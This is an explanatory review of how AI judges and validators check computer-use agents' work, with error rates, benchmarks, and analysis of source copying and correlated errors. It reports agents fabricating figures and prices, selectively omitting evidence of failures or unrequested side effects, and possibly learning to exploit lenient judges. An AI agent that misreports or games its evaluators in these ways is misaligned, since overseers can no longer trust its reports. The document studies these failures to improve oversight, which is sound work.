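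6. **Check the assumptions.** The verifier compares the rubric's assumptions with the screenshots. It also keeps a score that a model gave using only the agent's text and actions.
7. **Score again with the images.** Where the agent's account conflicts with a screenshot, the screenshot takes precedence.
8. **Look for side effects.** A model searches for things the agent did that nobody requested.
9. **Judge the outcome.** A model decides whether the user's goal was met.
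10. **Diagnose the failures.** The verifier classifies each error and identifies the step where it occurred.

Writing the rubric first prevents the model from tailoring the requirements to whatever the agent did. In early versions, the model wrote the rubric and scored the agent in one call, and it sometimes chose lenient requirements that the agent had already met. It also invented requirements. When a user asked for a live music event in Nashville and songs by its performers, the agent lost points for omitting ticket prices and web links, which the user had not requested. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Under the improved rubric, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

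In the face wash task, the user wanted to buy a face wash on Amazon that a men's magazine had ranked best. One screenshot scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the purchase, while the last screenshot scored 0 for identifying the product and 10 for the purchase. The verifier can therefore use a different screenshot as evidence for each requirement. If two screenshots tie, it uses the later one, which is more likely to show the current state.

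Scoring twice, once with the screenshots and once without, exposes invented claims. A model that sees everything at once may use the screenshots to fill gaps in the agent's account without noticing that the agent had no basis for a statement. The verifier can look more closely where the two scores differ. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a quality score by 6.2%, but the research summary on its screen gave 2.8%.

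The rules for comparing a statement with the screenshots distinguish five situations.

| Situation | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A booking calendar is visible, and the agent reports that there is no booking system | Fail |
| Fabrication | The agent reports a price that appears in no screenshot | Fail |
| Omission | The agent names the best hockey team in a conference after checking one of its two divisions | Fail |
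| Reasonable inference from absence | No page has any booking option, and the agent reports that online booking isn't available | Pass |
| Unstated visual confirmation | The user wants female cardiologists, and the photographs confirm the agent's unexplained choices | Pass |

The fabrication rule works only if the screenshots show everything the agent read. A collector that reads a page's text directly could correctly report a price from below the visible area, and the verifier would treat that price as invented unless it also had the text.

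The verifier reports the quality of the work and the outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page can receive full marks for its work, while the outcome is a failure because the user doesn't have the product. Side effects count against both. In one case, the user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the cart.

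Verification takes a lot of computation. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three requirements needed 65 model calls, although the verifier can make most of them at the same time.

### How often is the Universal Verifier wrong?

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Their own annotators labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators working through Browserbase labelled another 106. The table gives the error rates for judging the outcome, including the older judges' rates after the team switched them to GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier used.

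| Judge and model | False acceptance, 140 runs | False rejection, 140 runs | False acceptance, 106 runs | False rejection, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The paper's headline comparison uses the older judges with their original models, which accounts for much of the gap. Switching WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2 cut its false acceptance rate on the 140 runs from 45% to 10%, but nearly doubled its false rejection rate. WebJudge also became stricter, and its kappa on those runs fell from 0.44 to 0.33.

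On the 140 runs, the Universal Verifier's design still reduced both kinds of error compared with an older judge using the same model. With GPT-4o, it accepted 36% of failed runs and rejected 12% of successful ones, compared with 45% and 24% for WebVoyager. With o4-mini, it accepted 15% and rejected 25%, compared with 22% and 33% for WebJudge. A careful procedure therefore improves a weak model's verdicts but leaves the false acceptance rate well above zero.

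Rosset and colleagues describe the false acceptance rate as "near zero", which fits the 140 runs better than the 106 outside runs, where the rate was 8%. But the team developed the verifier using those 140 runs, repeatedly changing it and measuring its agreement with the labels. The 8% is therefore a better guide to how it would perform on new work.

Even an 8% false acceptance rate can be a problem when most runs fail. The published rates imply that only about 18 of the 106 runs succeeded. The verifier would have accepted about 12 of those and seven of the 88 failures, so more than a third of the runs it accepted had failed. The 31% false rejection rate is also uncertain, because it represents five or six rejections among only about 18 successes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 55%.

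The outside annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's output, then changed some of their labels after reading its verdict and reasons. The table compares the verifier with these revised labels. Measured against the original labels, its false acceptance rate was 5%, but its false rejection rate was 62%.

The lower false rejection rate is the better estimate if the annotators were right to change their minds, but the true rate is closer to 62% if they deferred to the verifier too readily. Either way, the second set of labels gives the Universal Verifier an advantage over the two older judges, because the annotators didn't see those judges' reasoning.

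This also weakens the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The verifier's kappa with the second set of labels was 0.58, similar to the 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. With the first set, its kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators.

The choice of judge can change an agent's published score a lot. When Rosset and colleagues rescored agents on WebVoyager's tasks with the Universal Verifier instead of the benchmark's own judge, the success rate of an agent running on GPT-5 dropped from 90.6% to 71.0%, and Fara-7B's dropped from 74.6% to 37.9%. The Universal Verifier rejects many successful runs, so the true rates probably lie between the two judges' figures.

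### AgentRewardBench, an earlier test of the judges

In 2025, Lù and colleagues released AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks with expert labels for success, side effects and needless repetition. No model-based judge they tested had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. Xue and colleagues later reported a precision of 82.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini, but it rejected many successful runs.

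Many of the cases are easy to judge. Rosset and colleagues found that 707 of the runs had used up their allowed steps, and the experts had labelled 663 of those as failures. A rule that rejected every such run would catch about 70% of all the failures in the benchmark without using any screenshots.

Some labels are also debatable. An expert on Rosset's team reviewed 30 runs labelled as successes and disagreed with the label on eight. In one of those eight, the task was to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent had chosen a screenshot from a phone.

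More recent judges tend to be stricter on this benchmark. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 of the runs, giving them the page's text outline instead of screenshots. Of the runs that the general-purpose language models accepted, 77% to 89% had succeeded, but these models also rejected 35% to 65% of the successful runs. Kev-4B, a smaller model built for quick decisions, rejected only 12% of the successful runs, but about a third of the runs it accepted had failed. All the judges had trouble detecting side effects.

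### Agreement bias

A judge that can read images may still be too willing to approve a failed run. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this agreement bias. They tested for it on about 1,300 runs from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve pictures, and OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. The judges saw every screenshot and action. Each benchmark's own programs determined the correct verdicts, after the team fixed errors in some of the programs.

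Every model accepted failed runs more often than it rejected successful ones. A proposed remedy, called self-grounded verification, adds a step before the usual judgment. The table gives the results with and without it.

| Model | False acceptance, usual method | False acceptance, two steps | False rejection, usual method | False rejection, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% | 49% | 4% | 10% |
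| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 35% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 13% | 14% | 15% |

In the first step, the model sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and writes what a good attempt should involve. In the second, it sees the whole run and judges it against those expectations. If the task is to buy the cheapest product of some kind, the expectations might include sorting the results by price. The model would then fail an agent that bought the first result without sorting, whereas a model using the usual method tends to find reasons to approve it.

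The Universal Verifier similarly writes its rubric before seeing the run. In both designs, the model sets a standard before the agent's account can influence it.

Several simpler remedies did little to reduce false acceptance. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash falsely accepted 53% of failed runs when it reasoned step by step, and 52% when it judged each run several times and took the majority verdict. Voting doesn't help when most of the votes tend to be wrong, and a single verdict on a failed run was right only 48% of the time. Restricting the model to "success" or "failure" raised false acceptance to 64%, compared with 53% when it could also answer "partial success". The two-step method reduced it to 29%.

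The two-step method sometimes rejects a run that got the right result carelessly. If the first search result happens to be the cheapest, the benchmark's program accepts the purchase, but the model may reject it because the agent never compared prices. Rejection may suit an office better, since the same shortcut could fail next time. A validator should still report that the result is correct but the method was poor, because the approver only needs to know whether this order is right.

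The judge's leniency also limits how much its feedback helps an agent. On VisualWebArena, an agent's success rate rose from 45% to 46% when it received feedback from the usual method while it worked, and to 54% when the feedback came from the two-step method.

### Judges rely more on the agent's words than on the images

A later study, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain why judges approve failed runs. It tested 27 models on 1,019 runs covering websites, phones, Windows and Linux. Three people independently labelled every run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The models saw the agent's reasoning and actions from the whole run, but only the last five screenshots.

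Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, at 89.7%. It scored 69.7% on a harder subset of 284 runs, many of which human annotators had also disagreed about. About 70% of those runs were failures, so a program that rejected every run would have scored about the same. Unlike that program, Claude made both kinds of error at similar rates, accepting 30% of the failures and rejecting 30% of the successes. Most of the other models were more lenient. Two thirds of all the errors were acceptances of unfinished tasks.

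*OSReward* then varied what the judges could see. Replacing the last five screenshots with the last three, or with the first and the last two, changed average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. For comparison, between 6% and 9% of verdicts changed when the same judge evaluated the same run twice.

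These judges give too much weight to what the first section calls asserted evidence. If the agent ends by saying that it has updated the billing address, the judge may accept this even when the final screenshot doesn't show the address. Failures visible only on the screen were harder to detect than planning mistakes, which were often apparent from the agent's own text.

The text includes useful evidence, such as the words the agent typed into a form, so removing all of it isn't a good solution. Removing only the reasoning while keeping the actions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. A validator could make its first judgment without the agent's reasoning and closing message, then read them to decide where else to look.

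Searching the recording more thoroughly also changes the balance of errors. On the 284 hard runs, Gemini 3 Flash scored 57.0% when it judged each run in a single call, and 70.4% when VeriCUA used it to search through the frames and zoom in on details. Most of the gain came from judging more strictly. The published scores imply that false acceptance fell from about 56% to 26%, while false rejection rose from 14% to about 37%.

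## Should the agent or the validator collect the missing evidence?

A validator can't find a fact that the recording doesn't contain, however carefully it searches. If an agent edits a billing address and the screenshots end before the page reloads, zooming in on them won't show whether the site saved the edit. Either the agent has to collect more evidence before it finishes, while the page is still open, or the validator has to collect it afterwards by inspecting the website, file or device directly.

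### An agent that proves its own work

In December 2025, Cai, Qin and colleagues, mostly from Tencent, described *SmartSnap*, a way to train phone agents to complete a task and prove they did. Each piece of evidence pairs an action the agent took with what the phone returned immediately afterwards. The software records both. When the agent finishes, it submits a closing message and the index numbers of up to three pairs, and a program copies those pairs from the record for a judge. The agent can't reword or invent an observation, as it could in a written summary.

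If the existing pairs are weak, the agent can take extra steps to produce better ones. For example, a dialog closes when the agent clicks "Add extension", but that doesn't prove that the browser loaded the extension. The agent can look for the new icon in the toolbar and submit that observation instead.

The agents and the judge read a compressed text description of the phone's interface instead of viewing screenshots, so the results don't show how well the method would work with cropped or blurred images.

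During training, the judge was DeepSeek-R1, a language model. It received only the task, the closing message and the submitted pairs, and was instructed to assume that anything not shown hadn't happened. It judged each submission three times, and the agent had to pass at least twice.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The evidence is relevant to the task | 0.2 |
| The evidence also proves that the agent completed the task | A further 0.8 |
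| The agent's output breaks the required format | −1.0 |
| The agent submits more evidence | A small penalty that grows with the amount |

Evidence of failure also counts as relevant. If the task is to turn off Wi-Fi and the agent submits a screen with Wi-Fi still on, it earns 0.2. By the end of training, agents submitted about 1.5 pairs per task on average.

### How much did proving the work help?

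Cai and colleagues tested the agents on 138 tasks from AndroidLab, a benchmark covering nine phone apps. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed. Fine-tuning trains a model on examples, and reinforcement learning then trains it using the rewards above. The models have 8 billion or 32 billion parameters.

| Model | No extra training | Ordinary fine-tuning | SmartSnap fine-tuning | SmartSnap with reinforcement learning |
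|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 20.3% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.1% | 19.6% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.1% | 22.5% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

The paper's headline gains, up to 26.08 percentage points for the 8B models and 16.66 for the larger one, are the differences between the last column and the same models with no extra training. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 726 training tasks, the gains are between 11 and 17 points. These gains may not come from collecting evidence alone, because SmartSnap's training examples came from different models and the ordinary fine-tuning had no reinforcement learning.

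The final scores came from a different judge, GLM4, which read the whole record of each run, so an agent couldn't raise its score just by selecting flattering evidence. But GLM4 is also a language model reading text, and the team chose not to use AndroidLab's rule-based checks. If the two judges share weaknesses, the training may have taught agents to exploit them, and some of the gain would then come from GLM4 accepting failed runs. The results show that the agents scored higher, but not that a validator makes fewer errors when the agent selects its evidence.

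### What the agent can leave out

Cai and colleagues reject written summaries because an agent has an incentive to omit its failures. It has the same incentive when it chooses index numbers, because they determine which pairs the judge receives. Every pair is genuine, but hiding a failure could raise the agent's reward from 0.2 to 1.0.

The rule that anything not shown didn't happen stops an agent from getting credit for success it can't prove, but it helps an agent that leaves out evidence of something it shouldn't have done. In the earlier example where the agent recorded three clips instead of one, a self-proving agent could submit a single saved clip, and the judge would have to assume the other two didn't exist. A web collector could likewise submit the $49 price and omit the footnote about a 20-licence minimum. The omission needn't be deliberate, because an agent that overlooked the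 footnote wouldn't know to include it.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a design for agents that operate software by sight, in which an agent never certifies its own work. A separate verifier, with no access to the agent's reasoning, does so by examining fresh screenshots. It requires visible evidence that the agent made the requested change, so the agent gets no credit for a setting that was already correct. It also checks that protected fields still have their old values. For example, if the agent accidentally changed a phone number while updating a billing address, the verifier would catch the error, provided the phone number was protected.

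### A validator that inspects the machine

VeriCUA, which Sun and colleagues at Google and the University of Hong Kong released in October 2026, collects its own evidence after the agent stops. With access to the machine the agent used, it works in four steps:

1. **Inspect the context.** VeriCUA lists the relevant apps, folders and databases to learn where the evidence might be.
2. **Write a rubric.** A model turns the task into separate requirements and marks each as mandatory or optional.
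3. **Run the checks.** For each mandatory requirement, a model writes two checks that use different sources where possible. A check might read a file, query a database or take a new screenshot. As in Sauron, a program tests exact values and a model handles the rest.
4. **Combine the findings.** VeriCUA judges each mandatory requirement by the rules for attested evidence described in the first section, and abstains if they don't settle the run.

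Inspecting the context first helps VeriCUA look in the right place without adding conditions to the task. For example, if a user asks an agent to save a note, the rubric requires a saved note with the right text. VeriCUA can check the folder it found, but the agent can still pass if it saved the note elsewhere.

For some requirements, someone must also arrange for a record to be made before the agent starts. "Take one video" means exactly one new video, so VeriCUA has to compare the phone's storage before and after the run.

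### How many failed runs still pass?

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a model that judged the final screenshot, and with a model-written program that checked the machine. The table gives the false acceptance rates on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). The last two columns are for VeriCUA alone.

| Benchmark | Image judge | Generated program | VeriCUA | Runs decided | Accuracy when decided |
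|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

The image judge was a weak baseline, since it saw only one screenshot and had to answer in one word. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA accepted three of 41 failed runs, and the published scores imply that the image judge accepted six, a difference that could easily be chance. The OSWorld figures, 28 and 56 out of 201, are much stronger evidence.

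Sun and colleagues report that about 18 of those 28 acceptances were right, because the benchmark's own program had wrongly failed the run. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar errors in OSWorld. Two people reviewed one agent's runs that OSWorld's programs had failed, and agreed that 34 of them, about a fifth, were successes. In one, the agent had switched Chrome to Korean with typed commands instead of the menus. Some of the image judge's 56 acceptances were probably right too, so correcting only VeriCUA's figure would make the comparison unfair.

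On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA also had full administrator access, so it could read everything that the benchmark's own program could. Few offices would have this advantage, since someone checking an order on a vendor's website can usually see only the pages. When VeriCUA was limited to the phone's interface, it still accepted only three failed runs, but it decided 45% of runs instead of 82%, and accepted 58% of the successful runs instead of 88%. Access to stored data helped it settle more cases, while its strict rules for passing a run probably kept false acceptances low.

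### What should happen after an abstention?

The published rates for OSWorld imply roughly the following breakdown, using the benchmark's labels.

| VeriCUA's verdict | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 114 | 28 |
| Reject | 4 | 136 |
| Cannot tell | 42 | 37 |

Treating every abstention as a failure would reject 42 successful runs, while treating them all as successes would accept another 37 failures. A person could instead review these 79 undecided runs, which are 22% of the total. If the reviewer judged them all correctly, overall accuracy would rise from 79.5% to about 91%. The 28 false acceptances would remain, because nobody would have a reason to review those runs.

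More checking can reduce abstentions. On a set of Android runs that included many difficult cases, Sun and colleagues repeated the verification and kept any decided verdict unless two decided verdicts conflicted. Three rounds based on stored data settled 78% of the runs. Adding a round that examined images raised this to 87%, which suggests that a different kind of evidence is more useful than repeating the same checks. The combined method wrongly marked two runs as failures, compared with about 20 for a majority vote that counted each abstention as a failure.

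When VeriCUA has only a recording and its detailed search doesn't find enough evidence, it falls back on its quick first judgment instead of abstaining. This happened on 23% of runs from the web benchmark WebArena. An office should keep those verdicts separate from the others, because they lack enough supporting evidence.

### Learning where to look

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a different system, also called VeriCUA. They trained a small judge to decide what to inspect, and a separate model, the probe, operates the live application. The judge reads the list of actions and the latest screenshots, then writes three to five checks. If some remain unresolved, it sends them to the probe, which takes up to 15 steps. The judge can start two such rounds.

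The choice of check can determine whether the probe finds anything. In one task, an agent had to add notes to every slide in a presentation. A judge running on GPT-5.4 had the probe compare all the slides, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained judge had it look for a slide with no notes, and finding one was enough to fail the run. In another case, the trained judge's request included the name of the menu that contained a setting, and the probe found the setting in two steps. When the request didn't include the menu's name, the probe stopped after nine steps without finding the setting.

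Wang and colleagues also examined 33 OSWorld cases in which the recording omitted the decisive state but the probe could still reach it. With the trained judge, 62% of the probe's actions went towards relevant evidence, compared with 48% with GPT-5.4. Aimless scrolling and waiting made up 5.5% of actions with the trained judge and 16.2% with GPT-5.4. These figures measure how well the probe searched but don't show how many of the 33 verdicts were right.

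The table shows how closely the largest trained judge (4 billion parameters) and GPT-5.4 agreed with each benchmark's labels when both used the same probe. GPT-5.4 also received two example checklists.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, desktop | 81.4% | 82.0% |
| MobileWorld, phone | 66.3% | 77.5% |
| WebArena-Verified, web | 58.5% | 62.8% |

Without probing, the trained judge scored 74% on OSWorld, so the extra evidence added about 8 points. The two judges were almost equally accurate there, although the trained one used 57% fewer tokens for probing. Its advantage was larger on phones and websites, which it hadn't seen in training. But even the better judge was wrong on more than a third of the web tasks, which are the closest to a web collector's work.

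### A judge that never gains by abstaining

The rewards that Wang and colleagues used in training discourage both hasty verdicts and unnecessary probing.

| Judge's verdict | No probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Uncertain or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the judge has a probability p of being right without probing, its expected reward is 1.7p − 0.7. If probing raises that probability to q, the expected reward is q − 0.3. For example, if probing would make the judge 95% likely to be right, the expected reward from probing is 0.65. Answering immediately then has a higher expected reward only if the judge is already more than 79% likely to be right.

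A wrong guess always carries a smaller penalty than "uncertain", so the judge never gains by abstaining. This may suit its purpose of giving another agent a yes-or-no reward after every training run. But it is a poor rule for an office, because if nobody can tell whether an order went through, a guess could lead the approver to pay twice.

### Starting with the cheapest evidence

Looking again takes time, and many runs don't need it. VAGEN, which Cui and colleagues described in February 2026, starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, which may contain mistakes. If the screenshot and summary aren't enough, VAGEN opens earlier screenshots, and only if those are inconclusive does it run commands or operate the application.

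On 361 OSWorld runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN agreed with human-corrected labels 92.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a judge that received the actions and the last 15 screenshots. The published scores imply false acceptance rates of about 11% for VAGEN and 24% for the judge.

The team also tested VAGEN without the tools for inspecting the live environment, this time using the benchmark's uncorrected labels. Accuracy dropped from 83.1% to 78.5%, while the average number of steps fell from 17.4 to 6.4. Inspecting the environment therefore added nearly 5 points of accuracy but took almost three times as many steps. The extra steps could be worthwhile for a purchase but excessive for a routine search.

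Operating the application helped VAGEN more than running commands did, since its accuracy was 79.4% when it could not operate the application and 82.0% when it could not run commands. In Sun and colleagues' phone tests, stored data made a large difference. The best source depends on where the application keeps the deciding fact and what the validator is allowed to read.

Checking the machine directly can also take less computation than searching the recording thoroughly. Sun and colleagues' VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run in its first set of live phone tests, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated program. On recordings, VeriCUA used between 150,000 and 378,000 tokens. The comparison is inexact because the tasks were different, but reading one stored value takes much less work than examining dozens of images.

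SmartSnap moves some of the work to the agent. Its judge reads only one or two pairs, but the agent needs training first, which Cai and colleagues did on 64 GPUs. A validator that inspects the machine can check an agent that had no such training.

### Can an inspection change the evidence?

Opening an unread message can mark it as read, and reloading a page after a payment might submit the form again. A validator that operates the application could therefore alter the state it is checking, or complete a task that the agent left unfinished.

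Wang and colleagues instruct the probe not to save, edit or delete anything, and they record the correct outcome before the probe starts. When Cui and colleagues run several checks on the same machine, they also use a second model to screen for actions that would alter important evidence. They recommend limiting the validator's permissions because instructions alone may not prevent a mistake.

Sun and colleagues enforce the restriction with a program. VeriCUA can use only a fixed list of reading commands, and the program rejects any input that might contain another command. It also compares digests of the relevant stored data taken before and after each set of checks. Reading the phone's clipboard still disturbs the screen, so VeriCUA does that last.

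A restored copy of the machine is safer still, because the validator can't damage the original. Restoring an Android snapshot took about 15 seconds in Sun and colleagues' tests. An office can't take a snapshot of a vendor's website, but it may be able to give the validator an account that can view orders but not place or change them.

### When nobody can look again

Repeating the agent's actions doesn't always recreate the same state. Wang and colleagues repeated each run six times and kept it for their tests only if every outcome matched and the final screens were nearly identical. Their agreement rates therefore apply to tasks that replay consistently. Many tasks on live websites don't replay consistently, because prices, stock and page layouts change.

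A new visit also can't show what a page contained earlier, as in the example of the changed licence price, or an error message that disappeared after three seconds. A completed order, however, should still be in the account the next day.

The validator should collect the missing evidence itself when the fact is likely to last, as with a saved address or an order. For a price, a stock level or a temporary message, the evidence has to come from the original visit. The agent can help by taking an extra step while the page is still open, such as expanding a footnote or reloading a form. But the validator needs access to the browsing tool's full record, not just the parts the agent selects.

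## When does a second source or a second model add information?

A validator can get evidence that the recording lacked by checking the page or the stored data again. It is quicker to find a second page that makes the same claim, or to ask a second model for its verdict, but either one adds information only if the result would probably have been different had the claim been false.

### Three reports or one press release?

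Suppose the office's collector reports that the vendor will stop selling annual plans next year, and cites three technology news sites. Bayes' rule shows how much this evidence should change the validator's confidence in the claim. In the odds form of the rule, you multiply the odds before seeing a piece of evidence by the likelihood ratio to get the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

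The validator starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. Suppose each site is four times as likely to publish the story if it is true as if it is false. If the three sites worked independently, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of 98%. If all three copied one press release from a rival company, the validator has only one piece of evidence. The odds are then 4 to 1, or 80%, because the sites would have copied the release whether or not it was right.

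Additional reports lose most of their value even when copying is only probable. Suppose each site, working alone, would publish the story 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false, and the second and third sites each have an 80% chance of copying the first. Once the first site has published, the second has a 96% chance of publishing too if the story is true (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8) and an 84% chance if it is false (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The second and third reports therefore each multiply the odds that the story is true by only 1.14. Starting from even odds, all three reports together give about 5 to 1, or 84%.

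### How to recognise a copy

Identical sentences are the easiest sign of copying to spot, but a writer or a language model can quickly reword a story to remove them. Links are more useful, since a validator can follow them back and may find that every article cites the same announcement. Publication dates can show that one page didn't copy another, because a page can't have copied something that didn't exist yet. Archived copies can help date a page when the site has changed the displayed date.

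Shared mistakes can reveal that one source copied another, even without a link between them. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) illustrates this with five databases that list where five computer scientists work. Only database A is entirely correct.

| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
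| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

D and E copied from C, and E added an error of its own, so a majority vote gives the wrong employer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. Without the two copies, the vote is right for everyone except Carey, for whom A, B and C each list a different employer.

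Two accurate databases will share many correct entries even if neither copied the other, because each entry has only one right answer. They are much less likely to make the same mistake independently. Dong and colleagues turn this into a formula, which can be written as the odds that one database copied from the other. Suppose an independent database gets 20% of its entries wrong, each entry has ten equally likely wrong values, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. Each shared correct entry then multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared mistake multiplies them by about 40, and each difference multiplies them by 0.2. Suppose also that the odds start even. C and D share two correct entries and three mistakes, so the odds are more than 90,000 to 1 in favour of copying. A and B share three correct entries and differ on two, so the odds are about 14 to 1 against.

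Counting shared mistakes requires knowing which entries are wrong, which is what the vote was meant to establish. The algorithm therefore alternates between estimating the true values and estimating which sources copied from which. A validator with a single claim can't do this, but it can look for smaller signs of copying in the surrounding text, such as the same misspelt name. In *Data Fusion*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) add a clue to the direction of copying. A database is probably the copier if its accuracy on the entries it shares with another is much higher or lower than its average accuracy.

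The method suits facts that rarely change, such as the author of a book. It can mislead a validator about prices, because three comparison sites that list an old price of $49 may each have read the vendor's page before the increase, without copying one another. It also works poorly when the copied source is a good one, because the sites then share few mistakes (*A Survey on Truth Discovery*, 2015).

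### Copies that come back as sources

Circular reporting makes one source look like several. For example, a Wikipedia editor may add a claim without a source, a journalist repeats it, and another editor cites the newspaper as confirmation. The article then has a respectable citation for a claim that nobody has checked. False stories spread across many sites before chatbots existed. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines.

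Language models make this loop quicker. Several chatbots repeated Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog contest within a day, and anyone who publishes such an answer creates another page for the next collector to find. Two AI-written pages can also contain the same mistake when neither copied the other, because different models often give the same wrong answer. A validator therefore can't assume that pages are independent just because they have no common link or wording. Repetition also matters for collectors. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (Sharma and Suchdev, 2026) cites tests from the DeepHalluBench benchmark in which agents favoured evidence they met early or repeatedly. None of this measures how many pages on the web are AI-written copies of one another.

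Running the collector again doesn't guarantee new sources. Sharma and Suchdev had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet 18 times each, with small changes to the request. They measured the overlap between two reports as the number of sources they shared, divided by the number of distinct sources across both reports.

| | OpenAI agent | Anthropic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sources cited per report | 7 | 35 |
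| Different sources across 18 reports | 21 | 391 |
| Average overlap between two reports | 44% | 5% |

A second run of the OpenAI agent would mostly have returned to the same documents, largely the companies' own filings. The Anthropic agent cited new web addresses almost every time, but the overlap figure only counts addresses, so 35 news articles about one earnings release would count as 35 sources. The company's filing is better evidence of its revenue than all of those articles.

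### What to do when sources disagree

If the vendor's pricing page lists $59 and three comparison sites list $49, the validator should first check whether the prices apply under the same conditions, since one might exclude tax, for example. It shouldn't choose $49 just because more sites list it.

If the scope matches, the validator compares dates. It needs the date each site obtained the price, which may be much earlier than the date the site last edited the article. A comparison site that recorded $49 in August doesn't contradict a price of $59 in September.

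It then considers how close each source was to the event. The vendor sets the price, so its order form is the best evidence of what the office will pay. Being close to an event can also give a source a reason to mislead. The vendor's page, for example, is poor evidence that its software is faster than a competitor's, and an independent test would be better evidence.

Past accuracy can justify giving one source more weight than several others. In *Data Fusion*, a source with accuracy A multiplies the odds of the value it gives by a weight of nA / (1 − A), where n is the number of possible wrong values. With n = 5, a source that is right 97% of the time has a weight of about 162, while sources that are right 60% and 40% of the time have weights of 7.5 and 3.3. If the two weaker sources independently gave the same value, their combined weight would be 25, so a different value from the 97% source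 would still be favored.

Some disagreements are about criteria rather than facts. When Sharma and Suchdev asked the agents to pay special attention to growth, four of the OpenAI agent's reports ranked Microsoft higher on growth because they allowed for risk, while two of the Anthropic agent's reports ranked Alphabet higher because it was growing faster. More sources wouldn't settle that, because the person who asked has to choose the criterion.

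If the conflict remains, the validator should report both values with their dates and return "cannot tell" on whether the claim is true. For a purchase, the office could then ask the vendor for a written quote.

### What a second validator adds

The arithmetic for models is similar. The validator from the first section wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 20% of sound ones. The office adds a second validator with the same error rates and accepts a claim only if both validators accept it.

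If two validators each make a given error with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, both make it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). The p² term is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from shared weaknesses. With p = 0.1, both validators accept an unsupported claim 1% of the time if their errors are independent and 5.5% of the time if the correlation is 0.5. The table applies this formula to 1,000 claims, of which 300 are unsupported.

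| | One validator | Two, independent | Two, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| False rejection rate | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 30 | 3 | about 17 |
| Sound claims rejected | 140 | 252 | 196 |

With correlated errors, the second validator stops about 13 more unsupported claims and rejects 56 more sound ones. A reviewer has to look at all of those. One acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is sound by eight (80% divided by 10%). Two independent acceptances multiply the odds by 64, but two correlated ones multiply them by only about 13 (72% divided by 5.5%).

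### How often do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies. These percentages aren't correlations, so they can't replace ρ in the formula.

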